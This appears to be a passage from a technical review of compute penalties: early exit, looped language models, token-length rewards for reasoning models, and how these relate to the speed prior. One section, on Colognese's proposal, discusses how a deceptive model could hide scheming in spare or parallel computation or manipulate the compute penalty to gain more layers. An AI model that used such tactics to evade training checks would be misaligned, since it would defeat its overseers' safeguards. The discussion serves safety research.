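The gradient moves probability towards the layers where $\ell_k + \lambda k$ is smallest. Suppose layer 12 has a loss of 0.50 and layer 24 has a loss of 0.45. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ per layer, the totals are 0.62 and 0.69, so stopping at layer 12 is better. With $\lambda = 0.001$, they are 0.512 and 0.474, and the reduction in loss outweighs the penalty for the extra twelve layers.

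Many early-exit methods do not penalize compute during training. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) describes two older ones. CALM can stop a language model when its prediction is confident enough or its internal state has settled, and PABEE stops when the outputs at several consecutive layers agree. Engineers choose the stopping threshold after training, so the reduction in compute does not affect the weights. Training may still encourage early answers by adding up the losses at all the exits, but this only improves the early layers' predictions and does not penalize the use of later layers.

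A finer method puts a gate on each unit, layer or block. If component $i$ takes $c_i$ FLOPs and its gate is open with probability $\pi_i$, training minimizes

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_i c_i\,\pi_i.$$

This penalizes width as well as depth. The penalty pushes each $\pi_i$ down in proportion to the compute its component uses, while the task loss pushes up the gates of components that help. But a half-open gate saves no compute, because the hardware must either run the component or skip it. Since that yes-or-no choice has no gradient, one option is to sample choices at random and reinforce the ones that turn out well, although Banino and colleagues point out that the resulting gradient estimates are noisy and need large batches of data. Moosa and colleagues face the same problem with exit depths and use a straight-through estimator, which makes a definite choice when the network runs,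 then treats that choice as a smooth probability when calculating the gradient.

If the gates respond to the input, the network can use less compute on easy inputs than on hard ones. In pruning, each gate usually has one setting for all inputs, and engineers delete the closed components after training. The smaller network that remains uses the same amount of compute on every input. Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative sub-networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If the router always picks the same number and the experts are all the same size, the FLOPs don't vary, so a FLOP penalty has no effect.

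### Looped language models

Since 2025, several groups have applied these ideas to looped language models, which pass each token through the same block of layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of such models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights that run up to four loops. As in PonderNet, an exit gate gives a probability of stopping after each loop. The model stops once the cumulative probability reaches a threshold set by the user.

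Ouro's main training loss does not penalize computation. Zhu and colleagues replaced PonderNet's geometric prior with a uniform one, which sets $g = 0$ in the formula above and makes the penalty per step zero. They wanted exits to depend on how hard the input is, without a general preference for less computation. Only the entropy term remains, to stop training from collapsing onto the last loop. Later loops predict better, so they get more weight in the loss, which trains them further and increases their weight again.

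A price appears in a second stage, when Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. They measure how much each further loop reduces the loss, call this improvement $I$, and train the gate to continue with probability

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50\,(I - 0.005)}}.$$

A loop is therefore worth running if it improves the loss by more than 0.005. A value of $w$ near 0 is meant to indicate that the model should stop, but a loop that brings no improvement still gets $w = 0.44$. The gate's training target therefore never gives more than a 56 percent chance of stopping at any one loop, which may contribute to late exits. Since the rest of the model is frozen, this penalty can't change how it computes.

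On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the smaller Ouro model scored 41 percent after one loop, 60 percent after two, 67 percent after three and just over 67 percent after four. With the fully trained gate, it scored 66 percent at an average of 2.5 loops, about two points more than with the gate from the first stage. A simple rule that stops looping when the internal state barely changes came within one or two points.

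Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, investigated why such simple rules do so well. They trained small models with up to six loops on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Some models used a learned gate to decide when to stop, and the gate's stopping probabilities also weighted the loss at each loop, as in PonderNet. Others were trained with fixed loss weights that gave more weight to early loops, and stopped when the gap between their two highest-scoring answers was large enough. The table gives the average number of loops each needed to reach a given accuracy.

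| Training | Stopping rule | 95 percent accuracy | 98 percent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss weights | Gap between top two answers | 1.4 loops | 1.5 loops |
| Simple learned gate | Gate | 2.8 loops | Not reached |
| Two-layer learned gate | Gate | 3.6 loops | Not reached |

To find the cause, Popescu and colleagues froze models from both kinds of training and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on models trained with fixed weights but did not fix those trained with a gate, so the problem was mainly what joint training had done to the loops. The loss for the fixed-weight models contained no penalty for steps, but rewarding correct early answers still made them faster than a learned gate did.

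Running fewer loops does not always reduce running time proportionally. One of the small models kept its accuracy while cutting its average from 6 loops to 1.26, but ran only 1.36 times faster because the loops were a small part of its running time. Popescu and colleagues estimate that stopping at the loop selected by the gate makes the smaller Ouro model 1.24 to 1.58 times faster. But Pagadala found that Ouro's released code runs all four loops and then selects the output of an earlier one, which saves no computation.

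Moosa and colleagues identify another way computation can go unpenalized. In one of their designs, a small module sets the number of loops for each token before the loops begin. Because the penalty counts only loops, a large enough module could do the loops' work itself without adding to the penalty. They keep the module small, and the modules that control stopping hold about 8 percent of the model's weights.

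### Do harder inputs receive more steps?

On artificial tasks with a known difficulty, networks penalized for computation often use more of it on harder inputs. With the learned gates of Popescu and colleagues, expressions with more operations exited later. Moosa and colleagues penalized their models for loops and gave them no information about which tokens were hard. In an artificial language, the expected number of loops still rose with the number of multiplications a token required. The correlation was 0.65 for models that set the number of loops in advance and 0.49 for models that checked after each loop whether to stop.

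However, extra steps don't guarantee a correct answer. When Moosa and colleagues tested their models on inputs larger than any in training, the models used more loops but still failed. PonderNet's success on lists with more nonzero entries than any in its training data may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

There is no agreed measure of how much computation a token of ordinary text needs. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) tested the allocation of computation indirectly, on school mathematics problems. When each token could exit separately, Ouro and another looped model, Huginn, were more accurate than with a fixed number of loops at the same average depth. The additional loops must have gone disproportionately to tokens where they helped. The savings can be small, though. The model in *AdaPonderLM* (2026) has a penalty on pondering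 and exits earlier on easier tokens, but it used about 3.7 to 3.8 units of computation where comparable models used 4.

In *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026), a gate controls how much each repetition changes the model's internal state. Over six repetitions, the hardest tenth of tokens gained about ten times as much as the easiest tenth, but the gate's values were almost uncorrelated with difficulty (−0.07 to −0.04). A model can therefore benefit from more computation on hard tokens even if its gate hasn't learned which tokens are hard.

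Learned exits also tend to come late. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that in Ouro and two other looped models, the top choice was already final after the first loop for 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens. Ouro's gate signalled a stop more than three loops after the choice had settled. Most of the change in the models' probabilities came after the top choice was fixed. Training rewards a higher probability for the right token even when that token is already the top choice, so these later loops can lower the loss without changing the answer.

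The way researchers set the threshold can change which stopping method looks best. Pagadala used 8,517 test questions to compare Ouro's gate with a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer would change again. The gate saved more loops when the only requirement was to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy on the development data, but the classifier saved more when a statistical upper bound on the loss also had to stay within one point. However, the classifier showed no clear advantage over an untrained rule that checks how much the answer probabilities change between loops. On a set of questions from outside its training data, the classifier stopped too early and lost 3.3 points of accuracy.

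### Pondering and early exit as speed priors

In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Colognese proposed using pondering and early exit to make deceptive models less likely. His theoretical version sets a low limit on average computation, searches for a program that performs well within it, and raises the limit until it finds one. If the limit rises slowly enough relative to the search, that program should use little more computation than it needs to perform well, leaving little for scheming.

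He first considers doing this with networks of increasing size, but retraining each one from scratch would take far too much compute. His pondering proposal instead runs one network repeatedly, letting it read its earlier output. Training starts with a few runs per task and allows more until performance is good enough, which caps the computation for any task. To reduce the average instead, a second model could predict how many runs each task needs, or the loss could penalize each run, which he compares to PonderNet. His early-exit proposal attaches outputs to intermediate layers and penalizes the later ones.

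Pondering can only add computation in jumps of one full network run. If a task needs slightly more than one run, the network gets two, and a deceptive program could use the leftover computation. These jumps can be large. Each loop of the smaller Ouro model runs 24 layers, and the second loop alone raises its MMLU score by 19 points. A smaller network would reduce the jumps, but a network that is too small may never learn the task. Early exit allows much finer steps, with an output at every layer or even within smaller parts of the network.

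With early exit, someone has to choose the penalty on later outputs. If it is too low, the bias towards less computation disappears, and if it is too high, the network can't use the computation that the task requires. Colognese suggests lowering the penalty gradually until performance is satisfactory, but then someone also has to choose how fast to lower it. Graves's experiments suggest that choosing the penalty could be seriously difficult in practice, because the same range of penalty weights produced both accurate networks and ones that barely improved on guessing.

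Both proposals can also miss parallel computation. A wider network can do more at each layer, so a deceptive process could run alongside the task without adding steps or layers. A penalty on the FLOPs of individual components would count that process but not distinguish it from useful work. Colognese hopes that better interpretability tools, used to study what happens inside a network, might eventually measure the relevant computation directly.

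Colognese also worries that a model that is already deceptive could manipulate the penalty. It might withhold a crucial detail until late in its computation, making its early answers poor so that it is given more layers. Ordinary early-exit training would resist this to some extent, because it also adjusts the weights to improve the early answers. Ouro's second stage would not, because it trains only the gate, which learns to allow another loop whenever the loss improves. For the pondering proposal, he suggests offline training for the model that predicts the number of runs, so that a deceptive network can't influence it to grant more computation than the task needs.

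## Charging a language model for tokens

A standard language model does nearly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, but the number of tokens can vary, and in reasoning models it varies widely. Before answering, these models write a chain of thought that can run to tens of thousands of tokens, each requiring another forward pass. A token penalty applies to the length of this text, so engineers can use one without adding exits or gates to the network.

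### How a length term enters the reward

A language model picks each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, and this choice has no gradient, so engineers use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, and a checking program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that this reward arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to tell which earlier tokens helped. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that question. Training makes all the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

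With this reward alone, a correct response of 50 tokens earns as much as one of 2,000. The simplest token penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token:

$$r = c - \lambda n,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $n$ is the number of tokens. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the short response earns 0.995 and the long one 0.8, so training favours the short one.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, charge only correct responses, and measure each against the other correct responses to the same question:

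$$r = c\left[1 - \lambda\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{n-\mu}{s}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' lengths, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.9. A correct response two standard deviations shorter than average gets about 0.98, and one two standard deviations longer gets about 0.82. Since $\lambda$ is below 1, even a very long correct response gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

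Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, wanted users to be able to choose the length. They added an instruction to each question to think for $n^*$ tokens, with $n^*$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a model called L1-Exact with the reward

$$r = c - \lambda\,|n^* - n|, \qquad \lambda = 0.0003.$$

A correct response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, whether it is too long or too short. This reward controls length but doesn't always save computation, because a model that could answer in 200 tokens loses reward if it doesn't fill the 1,000 it was told to use. Further training with a different reward produced L1-Max, which treats the target as a budget:

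$$r = c \times \text{clip}\big(\lambda(n^* - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big).$$

The clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A correct response that uses exactly its budget earns 0.5. If $\lambda$ is again 0.0003, the reward rises to 1 at about 1,670 tokens under budget and falls to 0 at about 1,670 tokens over. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another reasoning model with the same two rewards, using the exact version for about 300 steps and then the budget version for about 100.

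In *L1*'s exact version, wrong answers also lose reward for missing the target. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, charge some wrong answers too. For response $i$, they calculate

$$b_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses to that question. They add $b_i$, multiplied by a weight, to the reward of a correct response. A wrong response gets $\min(0, b_i)$ instead. If the lengths run from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, a correct response gets 0.5 at the short end, 0 in the middle and −0.5 at the long end. A wrong response gets no bonus for being short but also gets −0.5 at the long end.

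### Soft penalties and hard limits

All of these formulas are soft penalties, which change the reward gradually with length. A hard limit instead stops the model at a fixed number of tokens and gives an unfinished response no reward. Length below the limit doesn't affect the reward, so with a limit of 4,096 tokens, a correct response of 4,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 100.

Even so, a hard limit can shorten responses considerably, because a model that writes close to the limit risks losing the whole reward. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), training under a 4,096-token limit shortened responses without a per-token penalty. Adding a soft penalty shortened them further and preserved accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a hard limit as their only length penalty and cut output by over 70 percent, with higher accuracy than earlier methods.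 They attribute the accuracy losses in previous work to the reinforcement learning procedure rather than the crudeness of the limit.

A limit works much less well when engineers impose it only after training. The S1 method cuts a model off when it reaches its budget, or inserts the word "Wait" to make it continue if it stops too early. Aggarwal and Welleck found that, at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, their models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than one controlled by S1, which often cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning.

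Some designs fall between the two. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* introduces LASER, in which the reward changes in a single step at a target length. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) combines a hard limit with a soft penalty that grows in proportion to the response's length and reaches 0.5 at the limit. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* shrinks the reward for a correct answer by a constant factor with every token, which works like a small penalty per token. If each token multiplied the reward by 0.9999, a reward of 1 would fall to 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.82 after 2,000.

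### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

Most tests of these penalties use small models and mathematics questions, whose answers a program can check. Arora and Zanette trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, that had learned to reason by imitating the larger model DeepSeek-R1. In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) started from the same two models. They also penalize tokens only in correct responses, but add a separate penalty for words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often introduce another round of checking. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a penalty that adjusts itself during training. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models trained with LASER alongside their own method. The table compares each trained model with the one it started from.

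| Penalty | Weights | Test | Tokens | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.1 | 7 billion | MATH, competition problems | −30% | −1 |
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.2 | 7 billion | AIME 2024, a harder competition | −36% | −2 |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Five mathematics tests | −53% | +5.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | 7 billion | Five mathematics tests | −35% | +2.7 |
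| Lee and colleagues | 1.7 billion | MATH-500, a subset of MATH | −62% | −0.4 |
| LASER, tested by Ling and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Four reasoning tests | −17% | −0.7 |
| LASER, tested by Ling and colleagues | 7 billion | Four reasoning tests | −22% | +1.8 |

The penalty did not cause all of these savings. When Lee and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for accuracy alone, it used 26 percent fewer tokens on MATH-500 and was as accurate as before. Arora and Zanette also saw responses get shorter with $\lambda = 0$. They suggest that their models had room to improve because the models had only been trained to imitate R1 and had never gone through reinforcement learning. This could also explain some of the accuracy gains in the table, as could the limit on length during testing. Ling and colleagues stopped every model at 4,096 tokens, so a model that wrote less was more likely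 to finish.

Average accuracy can also hide losses on the hardest questions. Yu and colleagues tested Arora and Zanette's method on the 1.5-billion-weight model and found that it shortened responses by 58 percent and raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but fell from 30.0 to 25.8 percent on AIME 2024. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Lee and colleagues' penalty left accuracy unchanged at 97.7 percent while cutting the average response from 2,814 tokens to 603. At the hardest level, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent.

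Larger models may write more unnecessary text on easy questions. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a length penalty shortened the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, the larger model could still find the right answer with 90 percent less reasoning.

### When training collapses

A token penalty can also cause what Lee and colleagues call reward collapse, in which responses become too short for useful reasoning and accuracy falls. Part of the cause is how GRPO, a popular training procedure, calculates the advantage. It subtracts the average reward for the question, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

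Arora and Zanette show what this division does when every response to a question is correct. The rewards then differ only because of length. Suppose they are spread evenly between $1-\lambda$ and 1. The shortest response has a reward $\lambda/2$ above the average, and the standard deviation is $\lambda/\sqrt{12}$, so its advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda/2}{\lambda/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.7.$$

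The penalty weight $\lambda$ cancels out, so lowering it from 0.2 to 0.002 would not weaken the push towards shorter responses. When Arora and Zanette tried this version, length and accuracy both dropped sharply. They left out the division in their main experiments, so a small $\lambda$ gives a small advantage.

Lee and colleagues apply similar reasoning to wrong answers. Suppose a model writes sixteen responses to a hard question and all are wrong. If the reward penalizes wrong answers for length, the shortest one gets a large positive advantage, however small the penalty, and training makes it more likely. The model learns to stop reasoning sooner on the questions that most require it. If the reward penalizes length only in correct answers, all sixteen responses receive zero reward and the question has no effect on training. A model that is right 20 percent of the time gets all sixteen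 wrong in about 3 percent of such groups. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a length penalty on wrong answers still favours shorter failures, but the effect is weaker because the gap between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of sixteen below 4, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to claim that the advantages can grow without limit as the responses become more similar in length. The problem is that the advantages stay large even when the differences in length are too small to matter.

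They tested the idea by training the model for 1,200 steps with a fixed bonus for short correct answers and various penalties on wrong ones. Before this training, the model scored 88.8 percent on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens.

| Charge weight on wrong answers | Accuracy after 1,200 steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
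| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, but the paper's explanation doesn't fit its printed formula. The formula gives a wrong answer a reward of $-w(1 - n/n_{\max})$, where $w$ is the penalty weight, $n$ is the answer's length and $n_{\max}$ is the maximum length. It penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, while the explanation assumes the opposite. If the runs used this formula, a push towards short failures can't be why they collapsed.

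Another comparison fits their explanation better. A reward of $c - 0.3\,n/n_{\max}$, which does penalize long wrong answers, ended at 68.0 percent accuracy and 561 tokens. However, the published method GRPO-LEAD also collapsed, although its formula as printed penalizes only correct answers for length. One of the two runs in the table with no penalty on wrong answers collapsed too. Lee and colleagues attribute that collapse to shortening correct answers too much, the problem that Arora and Zanette had described. Penalizing only correct answers removes one incentive to give short wrong answers, but results from one small model and so few runs don't establish how much it helps.

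The length that the reward favours also matters. L1-Exact applies its length penalty to wrong answers and uses GRPO, yet Aggarwal and Welleck trained it for 700 steps and kept its accuracy within about a point of a comparable model without length control. Its reward favours the requested length, so a very short wrong answer usually earns less than a wrong answer near that length.

Several groups try to prevent collapse by varying the penalty during training. Kimi Team and colleagues begin without one because it slowed early progress. Light-R1 limits the bonus for short correct answers to prevent an early collapse, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Lee and colleagues use a self-adjusting penalty that applies only to correct answers, measures their length against a budget that follows the recent average, and cuts its own weight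 by 5 percent when accuracy drops by two points or more. It remained stable for all 1,200 steps. Arora and Zanette trained for only 100 steps, so their results don't show whether leaving out the division would prevent collapse in a longer run.

### From tokens to FLOPs

Engineers usually treat a saving in tokens as a saving in computation. Aggarwal and Welleck, for example, define the compute budget as the number of generated tokens. For a single model that writes one token at a time, this is a reasonable measure. Each token takes about two FLOPs per active weight, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. (In a mixture-of-experts model, only the selected experts' weights are active.)

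There is also the cost of attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text. In each layer, the model compares the new token with every earlier one and then combines information from them. Each of these operations takes about two FLOPs per earlier token for every unit of the model's width. For a model with $N$ active weights, $L$ layers and width $d$, a token that follows $m$ others therefore takes about

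$$2N + 4Ldm \text{ FLOPs}.$$

Adding this up over a response of $n$ tokens, and leaving out the question itself, gives

$$2Nn + 2Ldn^2.$$

In a model with 7 billion weights, 28 layers and a width of 3,584, the weights account for 14 billion FLOPs per token. Attention adds 1.6 billion per token after 4,000 tokens and matches the weights after about 35,000. Because attention's total computation grows with the square of response length, shortening a long response cuts FLOPs by a larger percentage than tokens. In Arora and Zanette's AIME test, the average response fell 36 percent, from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000. The same cut would save about 40 percent of the FLOPs in a model of these dimensions.

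### What a token count leaves out

A forward pass takes about the same number of FLOPs whatever the model computes in it, so a token penalty encourages the model to do more useful work in each pass. Graves suspected that his networks did this under a heavy ponder cost. Training can also build some of the reasoning into the weights, so that the model no longer needs to write it out. In both cases total FLOPs fall with the token count, but the amount of reasoning may not fall in proportion. Scheming that fits inside the forward passes the model already makes also adds no tokens, just as parallel computation adds no layers.

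Some models that aren't looped also do extra computation between tokens. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* describes LiteReason, which replaces part of the written reasoning with internal steps. On a yes-or-no task about stories, combining LiteReason with a length penalty gave better accuracy and efficiency than either alone. A penalty based only on written tokens would not count the internal steps.

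A token count can also miss the compute used for search during generation. Ling and colleagues' method pauses after each reasoning step and tries several words that could begin the next one, such as "Wait" or "So". It runs the model once for each candidate and favours words that seem likely to lead to a correct and short solution. On average, it reduced tokens by about 22 percent and raised accuracy by about 4 points. Ling and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but the token count leaves out the extra forward passes. In a related experiment they ran, the words that opened each step made up 2.9 percent of the text, which implies about 34 tokens per step. At that length, with ten candidates per step, the extra passes would add about 29 percent to the FLOPs and cancel the saving, though hardware can run them in parallel.

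The wording can also change. "So the sum of the two numbers must be equal to 42" and "sum = 42" express the same step, but the second takes far fewer tokens. A model that learns to write the second way saves real FLOPs while keeping the same reasoning steps. Evidence suggests that short responses also omit some reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck compared their model's 512-token and 4,096-token responses and found that words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in the longer ones, and words associated with drawing conclusions were two to ten times as frequent. Most words associated with exploring alternatives were relatively less common in the longer responses, though "alternatively" was an exception.

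Token counts are most misleading when they compare models of different sizes. On MATH, Arora and Zanette found that the original 7-billion-weight model used about 4,000 tokens per question and the 1.5-billion-weight model about 5,200, and suggested that bigger models are more token-efficient. But at two FLOPs per weight per token, the larger model used about 56 trillion FLOPs per question and the smaller one about 16 trillion. The larger model was also more accurate, at 93 percent against 84.5 percent, so the extra computation may well have been worthwhile. In another comparison, the smaller model was more accurate. L1-Max, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 48.5 percent on four mathematics tests with 866 tokens per question, while Llama-3.3-70B averaged 41.2 percent with 824. Their token counts were similar, but the Llama model used some 44 times as many FLOPs.

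### What the penalty selects

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already write many different responses to a question, and mostly changes how often it writes each one. Kimi Team and colleagues derive their training method from an objective that rewards good responses but penalizes the model for moving too far from its current behaviour. The exact solution is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

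where $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(y)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ before and after the update, $\tau$ sets how strongly the model resists change, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model gives a long correct response 99 percent of the time and a short correct one 1 percent of the time. With the length term, the long response gets a reward of 0.8 and the short one gets 1. If $\tau$ is 0.1, one update multiplies the odds of the short response by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 7 percent. After three updates, its probability reaches 80 percent. A response with zero probability would stay at zero. In practice, training adjusts weights that all responses share, so it can make new responses possible. But training uses only responses the model writes, and with eight or sixteen attempts per question, a response with a probability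 of one in a million will almost never appear.

Some evidence suggests that the model can already produce better responses. Ling and colleagues many times chose the opening word of each reasoning step at random. A few combinations of opening words led to responses that were both shorter and more accurate than the model's usual output, although some of them probably did well by luck. Arora and Zanette needed only 100 training steps, which also suggests that their models already had most of the ability to reason briefly.

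Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty needn't reduce accuracy, but their assumptions exclude these limits. They assume that training can give any response any probability, separately for each question, and that every question has at least one correct response. The best model then always gives the shortest correct response, which for most mathematics questions would be the answer without any reasoning. The proof doesn't show how the network would compute that answer within its forward passes.

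When asked what 1 + 1 is, the original 7-billion-weight model took more than a page to answer. A model trained with the penalty reached the answer within a few tokens. Each of those tokens still takes about 14 billion FLOPs, although a calculator can compute the sum with one addition.

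## Three differences between a compute penalty and the speed prior

Bayes' rule turns a compute penalty into a prior, so the penalty and the speed prior can be compared directly. Let $L$ be the task loss, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the training data, and let $T$ be the computation the network uses. Then

$$e^{-(L+\lambda T)} = P(\text{data}\mid\text{network}) \times e^{-\lambda T}.$$

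By Bayes' rule, a network's probability given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. The network with the lowest $L + \lambda T$ is therefore the most probable one under a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda T}$. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship for description length, treating the negative base-2 logarithm of a network's prior probability as the number of bits needed to describe the network.

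Engineers usually average the loss over the training examples, which makes the implied prior much steeper. With $N$ examples, minimizing $L/N + \lambda T$ is equivalent to minimizing $L + \lambda N T$, so the implied prior is $e^{-\lambda N T}$. With a million examples, a penalty of 0.001 per step added to the average loss is equivalent to 1,000 per step added to the total loss. From here on, $\lambda$ is the penalty weight relative to the total loss.

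### The price of another step

The weight that a speed prior gives a program falls as $1/T$, so doubling the running time halves it. The prior implied by a compute penalty falls exponentially with $T$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 divides the implied prior by $e$, or about 2.7, while going from a million steps to two million divides it by $e^{1{,}000}$, a number with 435 digits.

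Under Levin complexity, one more step adds $1/(T \ln 2)$ bits, the derivative of $\log_2 T$. This is about 0.0014 bits at 1,000 steps and a thousandth of that at a million. The penalty instead adds $\lambda/\ln 2$ bits for every step, so the two amounts are equal at $T = 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, each step adds fewer bits under the penalty up to 1,000 steps and more after that, but the penalty's total doesn't overtake $\log_2 T$ until about 9,100 steps.

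This difference matters for the argument about deception because a flat penalty per step is much more effective than a speed prior against scheming that takes a fixed share of a long computation. Under Levin complexity, scheming that makes a program run 1 percent longer adds only 0.014 bits, however long the program runs. Under the flat penalty, ten extra steps in a thousand also add 0.014 bits, but ten thousand extra steps in a million add 14 bits.

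Banino and colleagues' PonderNet uses an explicit exponential prior, a geometric distribution in which each additional step multiplies the probability by the same factor. If the average is ten steps, the probability of running for more than a hundred is about 1 in 38,000, whereas Schmidhuber's postulate would allow a total probability of up to 1 in 100 for everything that takes more than a hundred steps. However, PonderNet's prior applies to the stopping times of one network and does not rank different programs.

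In practice, a logarithmic penalty can be slightly larger than the plain logarithm of the running time. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) scores small programs by their length plus the number of bits needed to write their running time in the Elias delta code, which includes the information needed to tell where each number ends. One step adds 1 bit, 16 steps add 9 bits, and 1,024 steps add 17 bits, whereas the plain logarithm of 1,024 is 10. The penalty still grows slowly, since a million steps would add 28 bits.

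*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives a reason for weighting programs by $1/T$, where $T$ is the running time. Suppose we solve a problem by drawing programs at random and running each one to the end. If we draw program $p$ with probability $\nu(p)$, the average time per draw is the sum of $\nu(p)\,T(p)$ over all programs. This sum can be infinite because there are infinitely many programs, and the less probable ones can run for correspondingly longer. Drawing programs in proportion to $\nu(p)/T(p)$ instead cancels the factor $T(p)$, so slow programs no longer dominate the average. The expected total time until the right program has run is then $T/\nu$ for that program. If it takes 1,000 steps and its $\nu$ is 1 in 1,000, the expected total is a million steps.

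An exponential prior would make slow solutions nearly impossible to find by this method. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it reduces the weight of a solution that takes 100,000 steps by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. An engineer who doesn't want such slow solutions may accept this, but it gives up the speed prior's ability to learn from data that took a long computation to produce.

Achille and Soatto use both logarithmic and linear penalties. To train a reasoning model, they propose a reward of $R - \lambda \log(T/\nu)$, where $R$ is the reward for the answer, $T$ is the length of the reasoning and $\nu$ is the probability that the model produces it. Like Levin complexity, this penalty adds the logarithm of time to a number of bits, here $-\log_2 \nu$. Reasoning of 1,024 tokens with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a penalty of 10 bits for time and 10 for improbability. For a user deciding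 when to stop a search, they instead subtract a fixed amount per token. They say that many current reasoning models are trained with objectives similar to the logarithmic one, but none of the token penalties in the previous section takes a logarithm of length.

### The price of stored content

Three programs correctly answer the same yes-or-no question about any 20-bit input. They run on a random-access machine, which can fetch any item from memory in a few steps. The first program searches through $2^{20}$ candidates and spends $2^{10}$ steps testing each. The second uses a direct algorithm that needs more code than the first but no search. The third is a lookup table with $2^{20}$ one-bit answers and 100 bits of code to retrieve them.

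| Program | Description length (bits) | Running time (steps) | Length plus log₂ of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 200 | $2^{30}$ | 230 |
| Direct algorithm | 1,000 | $2^{10}$ | 1,010 |
| Lookup table | 1,048,676 | $2^5$ | about 1,048,681 |

The search program scores lowest on the measure that defines Levin complexity, even though the direct algorithm is a million times faster. The direct algorithm's speed saves only 20 bits, while its code is 800 bits longer. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice, which widens the gap from 780 bits to 1,580.

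Now replace the logarithm with a flat charge, so that the score is $|p| + \lambda T$ with $\lambda$ in bits per step. The direct algorithm beats the search when

$$\lambda > \frac{1{,}000 - 200}{2^{30} - 2^{10}} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-7},$$

and the lookup table beats the direct algorithm when

$$\lambda > \frac{1{,}048{,}676 - 1{,}000}{2^{10} - 2^5} \approx 1{,}056.$$

The flat penalty therefore favours the direct algorithm over a range in which the highest $\lambda$ is more than a billion times the lowest. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that a time penalty would disfavour programs that search through possible outputs. In this example, the flat penalty disfavours the search throughout that range, but the speed prior favours it.

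A compute penalty doesn't include the program-length term $|p|$. If it penalizes only time, a lookup table has the lowest score at every positive $\lambda$, though this alone doesn't establish that real networks memorize under such a penalty.

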